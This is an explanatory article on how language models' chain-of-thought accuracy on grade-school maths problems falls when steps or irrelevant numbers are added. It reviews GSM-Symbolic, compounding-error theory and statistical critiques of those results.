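# How chain-of-thought accuracy falls with added steps and irrelevant numbers, and what this shows

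## What the tests measure

Large language models are programs that write text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model picks each one based on all the text before it. Many of these models get more maths problems right when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Even then, accuracy often falls when a problem needs more steps or when someone adds a number that has nothing to do with the answer. Researchers have built tests around these two changes to find out whether a model that solves an ordinary school problem has understood it, in some sense that would carry over to a longer or more cluttered version.

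### Prompts, shots and reasoning models

A prompt is the text that gives a language model its task. Besides the question, it may include a few solved problems for the model to imitate. Researchers call each of these a shot, so an eight-shot prompt has eight solved problems before the real one. Before 2022, the usual example was a question followed by a bare answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the working in between. In one of its examples, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The old format gives only the answer, 11, while the new one first shows that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. A large model given eight such examples writes steps for the new question too, and this made the technique standard for maths problems.

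Wei and colleagues argued that a model that breaks problems into steps can spend more computation on problems that need more steps. They also hoped the steps would show where a wrong answer came from, but left open how closely the written steps match the model's internal computation.

Studies differ in how many worked examples they include in the prompt. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) used eight. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) mostly used one, and in some runs used none, only the instruction "Let's think step by step". The content of the examples also matters. If a worked example contains an irrelevant number and its solution ignores it, the prompt already includes a case of the distraction being tested.

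A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, without being prompted to, because its makers have trained it to do so. They usually use reinforcement learning, which makes a behaviour more likely when it earns a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the procedure in detail. An early version of the model wrote its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, and produced 16 responses to each question. Simple rules rewarded a correct final answer and adherence to the format, and training shifted the model towards the responses that scored above their group's average. The reward did not depend on whether the steps in between were sound. Even so, the responses grew longer during training and came to include checks and second attempts. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026),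 the dominant recipe now trains a model on example solutions first and then applies reinforcement learning.

Most of the tests start from GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 grade-school maths word problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They had people write varied problems from scratch, using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In a typical problem, Beth bakes 4 batches of 2 dozen cookies, 96 in all, and shares them among 16 people, so each person gets 6. A bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every problem in the set, so if a model solves the original and fails an altered version, missing mathematical knowledge is an unlikely cause. However, the problems have been public since 2021, and a model's training text may include some of them with their answers.

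### Three different lengths

People speak loosely of "longer" problems, and the word covers three quantities that need not move together.

Required steps are the operations that a correct solution needs, regardless of how a model tackles the problem. Researchers count them in different ways. Shi and colleagues counted the sentences in the reference solution. In *GSM-∞*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) treated a problem as a graph, with a node for every quantity and arrows to show which quantities determine which others, and counted the operations on the shortest route to the answer. Counts differ even for GSM8K. Cobbe and colleagues put its problems at 2 to 8 steps, while Zhou and colleagues counted 2 to 12 operations in the test problems, mostly 3 or 4. Some required operations are also not stated in the problem. If Mary earns 20 dollars in the morning and 25 in the afternoon, finding her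 total for the day takes an addition that the problem never spells out. Any figure for accuracy lost "per step" therefore depends on how the steps are counted.

Text length is the number of tokens in the problem given to the model. It can grow without increasing the number of required steps. In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) padded questions that depend on two facts to five lengths between about 250 and 3,000 tokens. In one version they padded the text by repeating the two relevant paragraphs, which made it longer without adding irrelevant information. That version separates the effect of a longer text from the effect of a distractor, which is added information that does not change the correct answer.

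In most test sets, though, problems with more steps also have more text. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) had this problem with its logic puzzles. Each puzzle is a list of rules and facts in the programming language Prolog, followed by a statement, and the model must decide whether the statement follows. A puzzle's depth is the length of the longest chain of rules in its proof. Depth runs up to 22, and the deepest puzzles have a median length of 62,000 tokens. Because every rule and fact is used in the proof, depth and text length had a correlation of 0.97, which is too high for statistical analysis to reliably separate their effects on accuracy. The paper therefore adds a second set in which several questions of different depth share the same text, and this reduced the correlation to practically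 zero.

This repair separates depth from text length, but the deepest questions now have the least irrelevant material around them. A shallow question about a long text leaves much of the text unused, and the unused part is a distractor.

Reasoning length is the number of tokens or steps the model writes, and it can change even when the problem stays the same. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave reasoning models the same problem on its own and after a long passage of Shakespeare, and the models wrote less when the Shakespeare came first. Reasoning length also doesn't reliably show how many steps a problem requires. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to solve mazes by writing out the operations of a standard search algorithm, so the number of operations needed was known exactly. The length of the model's output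 tracked that number only loosely, and most closely on mazes like those it had trained on.

An experimenter sets two of the three lengths, the required steps and the text length, by writing the problem, and can compare two versions that differ in only one of them. The model determines the third, the length of its own reasoning, unless someone makes it stop early or continue. Comparing reasoning length across problems is misleading because harder questions draw longer reasoning on average, according to the analysis in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025). Long chains of thought would therefore tend to accompany wrong answers even if length did no harm. A fairer comparison uses several attempts at the same question.

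### One problem in four versions

Here is an invented problem like those in GSM8K. A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 30. How many rolls are left? Solving it takes two steps: 6 × 8 = 48, then 48 − 30 = 18.

| Version | What the text adds | Required steps | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 2 | 18 |
| Added step | She shares the rest equally among 3 shelters. How many does each get? | 3 | 6 |
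| Off-topic number | Her oven is 9 years old. | 2 | 18 |
| Number that looks relevant | 5 of the rolls are smaller than usual. | 2 | 18 |

Adding the shelters makes the problem harder for people too, since they make more mistakes in longer calculations. Some loss of accuracy is therefore expected, and its size should be compared with the loss that one more operation should cause. This comparison is imperfect because the shelters also lengthen the text, change the question, and introduce a division, while the original needed only a multiplication and a subtraction. Mirzadeh and colleagues, who add clauses to GSM8K problems in a similar way, warn that one more clause may not add exactly one step.

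The sentence about the oven, by contrast, leaves every line of the solution unchanged, so a reader can ignore it. Shi and colleagues used sentences like this one, among other kinds, to build GSM-IC, a set of GSM8K problems with one irrelevant sentence added to each.

The 5 small rolls are harder to dismiss, because in school problems a number attached to the things being counted usually matters. A model that subtracts the 5 gets 18 − 5 = 13. Mirzadeh and colleagues called this kind of added clause a "No-Op", for "no operation". It is written to look as if it calls for an operation, but it doesn't. The 5 is irrelevant here because the question asks how many rolls are left, and a small roll is still a roll. If the question asked for full-size rolls, the 5 would matter, and the problem would have no answer, because nobody knows how many of the small ones the baker sold.

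Zhou and colleagues found a way to generate any number of these confusable distractors. They add quantities that depend on the real ones but aren't needed for the solution. For example, the baker problem could include the sentence "She owns twice as many bread tins as trays." Its mention of the trays may lead a solver to multiply, but the number of tins doesn't affect the number of rolls.

### What "robust understanding" could mean

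A researcher who uses these tests to argue that a model understands, or fails to understand, might have any of three properties in mind.

One property the tests measure is how well a model's answer stays the same under changes that should not matter. A model with this property answers 18 with or without the oven, and with or without the small rolls. The natural measure is the difference in accuracy between the original and altered problems. But an average can hide much inconsistency, because a model may solve the version with the oven and miss one with a shoe size. Shi and colleagues therefore also used a stricter score, which credits a problem only if the model solves every variant.

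Another is that the model can carry the same procedure to greater length. Someone who can subtract one day's sales from the stock can do it for thirty days, given patience and paper. Mirzadeh and colleagues call this length generalisation, the ability to apply known logical steps to larger inputs. Al-Negheimish and colleagues similarly expect that a model that has learned a robust version of the proof procedure should, in principle, cope with proofs deeper than those in earlier benchmarks. The qualifier matters because someone who knows a procedure can still make slips, and a test of length has to allow for these before it can count against understanding.

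The last property is that the right answer comes from the right quantities. A score can miss this. In the shelter version of the baker problem, the correct answer is 6, which is also the number of trays, so a response that copied the first number in the text would get full marks. Cobbe and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that some solutions reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, and a reinforcement-learning reward for final answers doesn't detect this either. The problem is worse for yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time. Al-Negheimish and colleagues dealt with it by planting a specific gap in each unprovable puzzle. They then checked whether the model's written reasoning named the missing fact, as it should if the model answered "unprovable" for the right reason. Such checks require the chain of thought, but the makers of some commercial models release only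 a summary of it, and even a full one may not record how the model reached its answer.

A system can be good at carrying out many steps but bad at ignoring irrelevant numbers, or the reverse. A pocket calculator can subtract thirty days of sales without an error, but it can't determine whether an oven's age belongs in the calculation. A model might be very good at leaving out irrelevant numbers and still make a mistake on the twentieth day.

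### Two readings of a wrong answer

If a model solves the original baker problem but fails one of the other versions, there are two broad explanations for the failure.

On the pattern-matching account, the model never followed a procedure for this problem. It reproduced the steps that went with similar problems in its training. Mirzadeh and colleagues favour this view. They accept that models can match fairly abstract sequences of steps, and they don't claim that models recite memorised text. But they define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal, and they suspect that models mostly do well where the goal is not new. On this account, a model subtracts the 5 small rolls because a number in that position was usually subtracted in its training problems. Accuracy should then depend on how closely a problem resembles the training material, and an unfamiliar clause may greatly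 reduce accuracy even if it adds no steps.

The other account is that the model does follow a suitable procedure but makes mistakes at some rate. Its per-step accuracy is the probability that it carries out a step correctly when the earlier steps are correct, and a longer problem gives it more chances to fail. Cobbe and colleagues gave an early version of this account, observing that a single mistake can ruin a solution because the models of 2021 had no mechanism for correcting their own errors. Reasoning models do go back and check, so they may recover from an early mistake. If this account is right, accuracy should fall as the number of required steps rises, by roughly the amount that the per-step accuracy implies, and adding an irrelevant sentence about an oven should lower it only slightly.

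Both accounts predict that accuracy falls as steps are added, so the fall alone does not decide between them. Irrelevant numbers seem to be the better test, but a defender of the error-rate account can reply that deciding which numbers matter is itself a step, which a model can sometimes get wrong like any other. If every failure can count as one more fallible step, the account no longer rules anything out. Both accounts can also be partly true, for instance if a model follows a procedure but is less reliable on steps that were rare in its training.

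The kind of mistake can help distinguish occasional slips from a learned habit of subtracting when the score does not. If someone runs the small-rolls problem many times, with enough randomness in the sampling for the responses to differ, slips should produce various wrong answers among the right ones, while the habit should repeatedly produce 13.

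## What theory predicts as steps are added

Simple algebra gives the loss of accuracy that the error-rate account implies as the number of required steps grows.

### The compounding baseline

If a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what came before, and never repairs a mistake, it gets all n steps right with probability p^n. With p = 0.99, it solves 92% of 8-step problems and 37% of 100-step problems.

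The same equation gives the length at which success falls to a chosen level s. Setting p^n = s and taking logarithms gives n = ln(s)/ln(p). Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this number the horizon length. For even odds of success (s = 0.5), a model with p = 0.99 has a horizon length of −0.693/−0.01005, or about 69 steps, and a model with p = 0.999 has one of about 693 steps.

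Any reasoner that sometimes makes mistakes therefore becomes less accurate as steps are added. A clerk who gets 999 out of 1,000 additions right has about a 50% chance of doing 693 in a row without an error.

It also follows that small gains in per-step accuracy let a model complete much longer problems. When p is close to 1, the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing without error is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a model with a tenth of the error rate can complete about ten times as many steps. Short problems barely show this improvement. On 5-step problems, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 lifts the score from 95.1% to 99.5%. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is. They also argue that critics have mistaken errors in carrying out a plan for an inability to reason.

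### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that a model never corrects itself, that its error rate stays constant, and that its errors are independent. Sinha and colleagues use it only as an illustration, since real models can break all these assumptions.

Self-correction raises the accuracy curve. If a model with p = 0.99 fixes half of its errors, its effective error rate is 0.5%, and the number of steps it can complete with even odds of success doubles to about 138. Checking can also lower accuracy, when a model changes a step that was right. Some wrong steps don't lower the score, because two errors cancel or the model guesses the right answer to a yes-or-no question.

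Accuracy falls faster than p^n if later steps are less reliable than earlier ones, and more slowly if the model improves with practice. Sinha and colleagues found that step accuracy declined when models kept a running total, partly because models tend to make more errors once the preceding text contains their own errors, an effect called self-conditioning.

The baseline assumes that errors are independent, which fails when some problems are harder than others. Suppose a model never errs on half of the problems in a test set and has a step accuracy of 0.98 on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 0.99, which under independence predicts 50% correct answers after 69 steps and 5% after 300. The model would get 62% and 50%, because all its errors fall on the harder half. Any mixture of this kind raises average accuracy above the baseline, especially over many steps.

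Self-conditioning also makes errors cluster, but it doesn't make error-free runs any rarer, because the chance of such a run depends only on how reliable each step is when all earlier steps are right. It lowers accuracy only when the model might otherwise have recovered from an error. It can mislead a researcher who estimates p from all the steps a model wrote, including those that follow a mistake. That estimate is too low, and so is the baseline calculated from it.

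### Dividing a problem into finer steps

A model can solve the same problem in more or fewer steps, depending on how much work it does in each line. The sum 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 requires six additions, which a model can write as six lines with one addition each or two lines with three each. *When More is Less* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of how this choice affects accuracy.

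Let T be the number of additions the problem requires and N the number of steps the model writes, so that each step covers T/N additions. In the simplest version of the theory, a step can go wrong in two ways. The model may set itself the wrong sub-problem, with probability T/C, where C stands for the hardest task that its training covered. Or it may set the right sub-problem and get the answer wrong, with probability T/(NM). Here M is the model's ability, roughly the number of additions it can manage in one step. The accuracy of the whole chain is then

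A(N) = α × [(1 − T/C) × (1 − T/(NM))]^N

where α is a constant that doesn't depend on N.

Adding steps makes T/(NM) smaller because each step involves less work. But the risk of setting the wrong sub-problem is T/C per step, however small the step, and the model runs that risk N times. If T/C were zero, adding steps would always help, so the fall in accuracy over long chains comes entirely from this fixed risk.

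For example, with the invented values T = 20, M = 25, C = 2,000 and α = 1, the model's accuracy rises from 20% with one step to 40% with 6 steps, then falls to 36% with 20 steps.

The best number of steps is

TZ / (M(Z + 1)), with Z = W₋₁(−(1 − T/C)/e)

where e is about 2.718 and W₋₁ is the lower branch of the Lambert W function, which recovers w from the value of w × e^w. When T/C is small, the result is close to √(TC/2)/M, and this makes the pattern easier to see. Harder tasks need longer chains, and abler models do best with shorter ones. In the example, doubling T to 40 raises the best length from about 6 steps to 9, while doubling M lowers it to about 3. The harder task also calls for larger steps, of about 4.4 additions each instead of 3.2.

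A longer chain doesn't make up for the extra difficulty. Even with the best chain length, the 40-addition problem comes out right only 14% of the time. Two separate 20-addition problems would both come out right 16% of the time. The theory therefore predicts a slightly larger drop in accuracy than compounding alone would cause, because T/C, the risk of setting the wrong sub-problem, grows with the size of the problem.

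Wu and colleagues tested these predictions by training small GPT-2 models on long sums, with a control token that set the number of additions per step. Accuracy rose and then fell as chains got longer, peaking at more steps for longer sums and at fewer steps for models with more layers. They found a similar pattern when they tested the public Qwen2.5 models on hard competition problems, where the best length fell from 14 steps for the smallest model to 4 for the largest. *Critical Thinking* (2025) also reports a peak across a range of models and tasks.

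One set of their figures doesn't fit the simple formula. On sums of 24 additions, a GPT-2 model was right 96% of the time with 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. Taking the 5th, 12th and 24th roots gives average accuracies per step of 99.2%, 99.0% and 98.4%. The steps in the 24-step chain should have been the easiest, since each was a single addition, yet they failed most often. Something about the long chain seems to have made its steps less reliable. Wu and colleagues describe an extension in which error rates vary between steps, which could more easily account for this result.

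The rise and fall alone also can't identify the cause, because other theories predict it from different premises. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) explains the pattern as a trade-off between chains too short to fit the task and chains so long that they generalise poorly. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) treats a chain as a series of choices that narrow down the answer. It also derives a best depth, but cautions that its results do not prove language models have one.

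### An error rate that grows along the chain

In the simple formula of Wu and colleagues, every step is equally reliable. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, instead propose that the error rate rises by a fixed amount with every step. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, they estimate a starting rate of 2% and an increase of 0.1 percentage points per step. Over d steps the errors add up to about 0.02d + 0.0005d², and the chance of a run without errors is at most e^−(0.02d + 0.0005d²). The squared term makes accuracy fall faster and faster. This limit drops to 50% at about 22 steps, compared with 35 if the error rate had stayed at 2%.

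They explain this by attention, which lets a model draw on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. A model rearranging a list has to look up the current order before each move. They argue that as the text grows, attention spreads over more of it and picks out the current order less sharply. They estimate that the model's total capacity far exceeds what the task needs, so they don't claim that the model runs out of it.

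The evidence for this mechanism is thin. Guo and colleagues measured how widely attention was spread in five public models and found that the spread increased along the chain. They estimate that this increase accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors. They attribute the rest to a loss of attention on the tokens that matter most, which they did not measure. Wider attention was also correlated with lower accuracy, but both change with depth, so the correlation could arise without one causing the other.

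There is better evidence that accuracy falls faster than it would at a constant rate. In the main test, a model had to turn one ordering of 8, 12 or 16 items into another by swapping neighbouring items, and to write the order after every swap. The number of required steps is the fewest swaps needed to reach the target order. The table below shows GPT-4o's results, with the last column calculated from the reported accuracies.

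| Swaps required | Accuracy | Share of the accuracy in the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 87.5% | – |
| 11–20 | 64.5% | 74% |
| 21–30 | 43.0% | 67% |
| 31–40 | 25.8% | 60% |
| 41–50 | 13.9% | 54% |
| 51–60 | 6.6% | 47% |

If the error rate were constant, the figures in the last column would be roughly equal. Instead, GPT-4o lost a larger share of its remaining accuracy with each further ten swaps. A statistical test on 5,000 puzzles also rejected a constant error rate.

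Errors that grow along the chain are one possible reason. Another is that puzzles that need more swaps also have longer lists, so each step may be harder from the start. Guo and colleagues point to other tasks where the size of the state is fixed and GPT-4o has a similar horizon, but a higher constant error rate could also produce that horizon. They also capped the visible output at 8,192 tokens, which would affect the longest solutions most, and did not record across all runs how often models hit the cap.

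Twelve models, the newest from November 2025, reached even odds at between 19 and 31 swaps. Their ranking depends partly on the measure used. Llama-3.3-70B, a public model from Meta, has a later horizon than GPT-4o (28 swaps against 22) but a lower average accuracy beyond 20 swaps. GPT-5 got past 2,100 steps in the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, so 31 steps is not a general limit for language models. But a running total is a single number, which is much less to keep track of than a list of 16 items.

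### Where the two predictions diverge

Guo and colleagues also tried to test their theory against a rival account, which they call preference-based and link to Wu and colleagues. On that account, models fail because they tend to write chains of the wrong length, and correcting this tendency should restore much of the lost accuracy. Guo and colleagues took this to mean that training a model on solutions of the best length should raise accuracy by at least 5 points, and that a prompt encouraging longer reasoning should raise it by more than 10. Their own theory predicted gains of less than 3 points from the training and less than 2 from the prompt. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the training raised accuracy by 0.9 points and the prompt by 0.8.

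These results provide little evidence about the theory of Wu and colleagues. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they set the rival's thresholds themselves. In Wu and colleagues' formula, extra length lowers accuracy beyond the peak, so the formula gives no reason to expect a general request for longer reasoning to help. The training is also a poor test, because its solutions used the fewest possible swaps but put each swap on its own line, the finest division available. Under the theory, the best chain for a long problem may do several swaps at once.

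The training experiment also used only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and 5,000 solutions. Telling models exactly how many swaps a puzzle needed raised accuracy by 5.7 points on average, enough to meet the rival explanation's threshold. Guo and colleagues therefore regard the training result as the sharper test.

Training raised accuracy from 86.5% to 92.7% on puzzles of up to 10 swaps, but only from 6.4% to 6.6% on those of more than 40. If training had made every step more reliable by the same amount, the benefit would have compounded, and the gain on the short puzzles implies that accuracy on the long ones would have reached at least 8.5%. This holds even if the error rate grows along the chain, as long as training leaves that growth unchanged. The model seems to have become better at short puzzles in particular, and not at the individual swaps that make up every puzzle.

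Guo and colleagues exclude most school problems from their theory because the problems need too few steps. With the GPT-4o estimates, the growth in the error rate would lower accuracy on a 4-step problem by less than one point. This growth is therefore unlikely to explain a large loss of accuracy when someone adds a clause to such a problem.

### A stability theorem

Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, makes a more general claim about systems that generate text one token at a time. Liao defines a model's decision advantage as the probability of the correct conclusion, given the model's internal state, minus the probability of its negation. According to the theorem, this advantage shrinks exponentially with the length of an unbroken chain.

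The exponential decay comes from one assumption, that each step multiplies the difference between being on the right track and being on the wrong one by at most a fixed factor below 1. Multiplying by that factor at every step produces the decay, much as repeatedly multiplying by p produces the compounding baseline. Liao says he does not derive the assumption, so the theorem doesn't establish whether reasoning decays this way. He also excludes backtracking and resets, which reasoning models can perform when they check their work. It isn't obvious that every step must lose information, since a model that writes down "18" can read the same number many lines later.

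### Evidence of more than compounding

If a model's error rate per step is constant, each added step reduces accuracy by the same proportion, so a graph of accuracy on a logarithmic scale against the number of steps is a straight line. A line that bends downwards suggests that later steps fail more often. Mixing easy and hard problems bends the line upwards, so a downward bend is stronger evidence when it appears in a mixed set, and an upward bend doesn't prove that a model recovers from its mistakes. These interpretations hold only if the steps in longer problems are no harder than those in shorter ones and the output limit is high enough for the model to finish.

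Better still, a researcher can take the runs that are still correct after 20 steps, measure how often they go wrong at step 21, and compare that with the error rate at step 5. Guo and colleagues came close to this when they found errors in 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and 8.9% of steps that followed an error. However, these figures average over all depths, so they show that errors cluster, but not whether a correct run becomes more likely to fail as it goes on. Even a rising error rate would not by itself show that the model lacks the procedure.

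School problems have too few steps to show a bend, so the size of the drop from a single added step matters more. A model that solves 95% of 4-step problems has a per-step accuracy of about 98.7% under plain compounding, so a fifth step of the same kind should lower its accuracy by about 1.2 points. If accuracy falls by 10 points instead, the model must have got the added step wrong in about one in ten of the problems it would otherwise have solved. The step may simply be hard, such as an awkward division, which a researcher can check by giving the model that step alone. If the model nearly always gets it right alone but not inside the longer problem, a constant error rate can't explain the loss.

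The same check works for an irrelevant sentence. If recognising that it is irrelevant counts as a step, adding it should lower accuracy by no more than the model's error rate on that judgement alone.

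## Adding steps to a maths problem

If a model solves most school problems and its error rate per step is constant, one more step should lower its accuracy by only a percentage point or two. In October 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues, mostly from Apple, published a test set that can be used to check this. They rewrote GSM8K problems with new names, new numbers, and one or two extra clauses. The scores come from models of that year and are now mainly of historical interest, but the dispute over what they mean applies to any test of this kind.

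### Templates with changeable names and numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues picked 100 problems from the GSM8K test set and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. Each blank has a range of permitted values, and conditions keep the answer sensible, such as requiring that a total divides evenly. A template for the baker problem might allow 5 to 12 trays with 6 to 10 rolls each, provided that she never sells more rolls than she baked. The researchers filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 test sets, each with one version of all 100 problems. They checked ten samples per template by hand and looked again at any problem that fewer than two models had solved.

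The test covered 25 models, from Google's Gemma-2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters, to OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The prompt contained eight worked examples from GSM8K. All but the two o1 models used greedy decoding, always picking the most probable next token, so each gave the same answer every time it got the same prompt. If one of these models solved one version of a problem and failed another, the new names or numbers caused the different result.

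Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the 100 originals. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, fell from 88.0% to 82.1%, and o1-preview fell from 96.0% to 92.7%, while GPT-4o barely changed (95.0% to 94.9%). Scores also varied across the 50 sets, and Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst were about 15 points apart. Changing only the names left scores close to the originals, though with some variation. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more, and changing both lowered it most.

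Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that a different name would not confuse a pupil who understood the problem, and they take the variation as a sign that models match problems to similar ones from their training. They also suspect that some GSM8K test problems were in the training text, which would inflate scores on the originals but not on the new versions.

### Whether new numbers made the models worse

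The score on the originals comes from only 100 problems, so chance affects it a good deal. For a model that gets 88 of 100 right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 93%, which includes Phi-3.5-mini's 82.1% on the new versions. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) made this objection in the blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* and tested all 25 models with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true accuracy had not changed. The difference was not statistically significant for 21 models. Three did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better.

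Two of those four results, the decline for the plain Gemma-7B and the only improvement, for the plain Llama-3-8B, may come from errors in the published data. In the results table of Mirzadeh and colleagues, the plain and instruction-trained versions of Gemma-7B have the same score on the new problems (25.6%) and the same spread between sets (3.25 points), although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama-3-8B also share a score and a spread. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested both plain models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. Gemma-7B scored almost the same on the originals (48.0%) and the new versions (47.7%), while Llama-3-8B fell from 55.0% to 47.4%.

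The evidence for a decline looks slightly stronger when the models are considered together. Ivanova and colleagues took one model from each of seven families, so that the models would be reasonably independent, and tested whether the group as a whole did worse on the new versions. Chance alone would produce a decline this consistent 2.3% of the time with the largest model from each family and 3.9% of the time with the smallest, which they call weak evidence.

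The appendix to *GSM-Symbolic* includes a one-sample t-test in which the drop is statistically significant for most of the models tested. The test allows for chance in the 50 new scores but treats the original score as exact, although that score is also an estimate, based on 100 problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues report this objection, attribute it to Ivanova and colleagues, and concede that the drops are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

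Mirzadeh and colleagues reject their critics' assumption that every answer is like a toss of a weighted coin, with the model's average accuracy as the chance of success. They reply that someone who really reasons would get any given school problem either always right or always wrong, whatever names it used. Gemma2-9B solves some problems in their original form but fails versions in which only the names have changed.

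This shows that Gemma2-9B is not an ideal reasoner, but not whether it is matching patterns or reasoning with occasional slips. A model that follows a sound procedure but sometimes makes mistakes would also fail some of the renamed versions. Keeping the numbers fixed makes the arithmetic equally hard in each version, but it doesn't rule out arithmetic mistakes, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues say.

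The new numbers may also have made the problems harder. Ivanova and colleagues examined the template that *GSM-Symbolic* prints as its example, which replaces the 62 toys in the original problem with a number between 100 and 500. They used a separate addition test to estimate that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in the problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is not far from the model's total drop of 5.9 points. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a somewhat larger model, the estimated difference was under one point.

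One template is not enough evidence, but Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers in the two sets of problems and found a clear shift towards larger ones in the new versions, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers did not increase significantly.

Długosz and colleagues also reran the test on 20 of the open models. Their statistical model gives each template its own baseline difficulty, because 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent problems. It then estimates how much the new versions change the odds of a correct answer. Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and none did significantly better. But 20 tests at the 5% level will produce one false alarm on average even if nothing has changed. After a correction for this, only the drop for Phi-2, an early small model from Microsoft, was still significant, with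 accuracy falling from 60.0% to 39.7%.

A result that isn't statistically significant can still be real. In the same data, 19 of the 20 models did worse on the new versions, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. Chance alone would rarely produce such a one-sided result in independent tests, but all the models took the same 100 problems, so anything that made the new versions harder would push every score down. The larger numbers are an obvious possible cause. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for number size, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

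Phi-2's 20-point drop disappeared when Długosz and colleagues asked it to write a short Python program for each problem and let a computer do the sums. With the simpler of two program formats, it even scored slightly higher on the new versions (66.6% against 63.0%). It had apparently been choosing the right operations but getting the arithmetic wrong. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant with any of four other layouts of the worked examples, so the original test may partly have measured sensitivity to prompt layout.

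This re-analysis covers only the versions with changed names and numbers, in open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. It leaves out the harder versions with added clauses and the versions with distractors, so the doubts it raises about new numbers don't apply to those results.

### One and two added clauses

One template asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call. The call costs 60 cents a minute for the first 10 minutes and 50 cents a minute after that, so the answer is 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = 31 dollars. In the version with one added clause, the price drops to 30 cents a minute after 25 minutes. The caller pays 6 dollars for the first 10 minutes, 7.50 for the next 15 and 10.50 for the last 35, or 24 dollars in all. The version with two added clauses also takes 25% off any bill over 10 dollars, which leaves 18 dollars.

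Mirzadeh and colleagues made a full set of problems of each kind. The table shows the accuracy of six models and how much of its previous accuracy, as a share, each model kept when a clause was added.

| Model | Base | One clause added | Share kept | Two clauses added | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 63.4% | 79% | 37.5% | 59% |
| Gemma2-27B | 88.3% | 80.7% | 91% | 63.4% | 79% |
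| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 81.1% | 88% | 72.4% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 93.9% | 99% | 88.0% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 94.3% | 100% | 89.1% | 94% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 95.4% | 103% | 94.0% | 99% |

The effect varied widely between models. Adding two clauses to school maths problems cut Phi-3-mini's accuracy by more than half. o1-preview, the best reasoning model in the 2024 test, scored slightly higher with the extra clauses, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

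For most of the other models, the second clause reduced accuracy by a larger proportion than the first. Mirzadeh and colleagues cite this acceleration as support for their view that the models do not reason formally, since the number of required steps grows only linearly. Under the compounding baseline, clauses that add the same number of steps should each reduce accuracy by the same proportion, as they do for GPT-4o-mini.

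But the added clauses aren't equal, since one clause can add more than one step. The original phone problem takes four operations: one subtraction, two multiplications and one addition. The new price band brings the total to seven. The discount adds fewer operations, a comparison with 10 dollars and then a percentage, but the problem didn't need either kind before.

The phone problem gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy would fall if errors simply compounded with each step. If the base problems take four steps, Phi-3-mini's 80.7% implies a per-step accuracy of 94.8%. The first added clause adds three steps, which would lower its score to about 69%, fairly close to the actual 63.4%. The second adds two more, which would lower the score from 63.4% to about 57%, but Phi-3-mini scored 37.5%. Compounding alone would explain that drop only if the second clause added about ten steps. For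 GPT-4o, the same calculation predicts 91% with one clause, slightly below its actual score, and, starting from that actual score, 91% with two, where it scored 88.0%. Compounding could therefore account for much of the loss from the first clause, but for Phi-3-mini it explains far less of the loss from the second.

Ivanova and colleagues point out that more arithmetic is one possible source of extra errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked whether the two sides were equal in the equations that the instruction-trained Gemma2-9B wrote in its solutions. On the problems with two added clauses, 97.1% of the equations were correct. At that rate, a solution with six equations would be free of arithmetic errors 84% of the time, yet the model solved only 41.8% of the problems. Arithmetic errors alone would bring the score that low only if each solution had about 30 equations. Most of the model's failures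 must therefore come from its choice of calculations.

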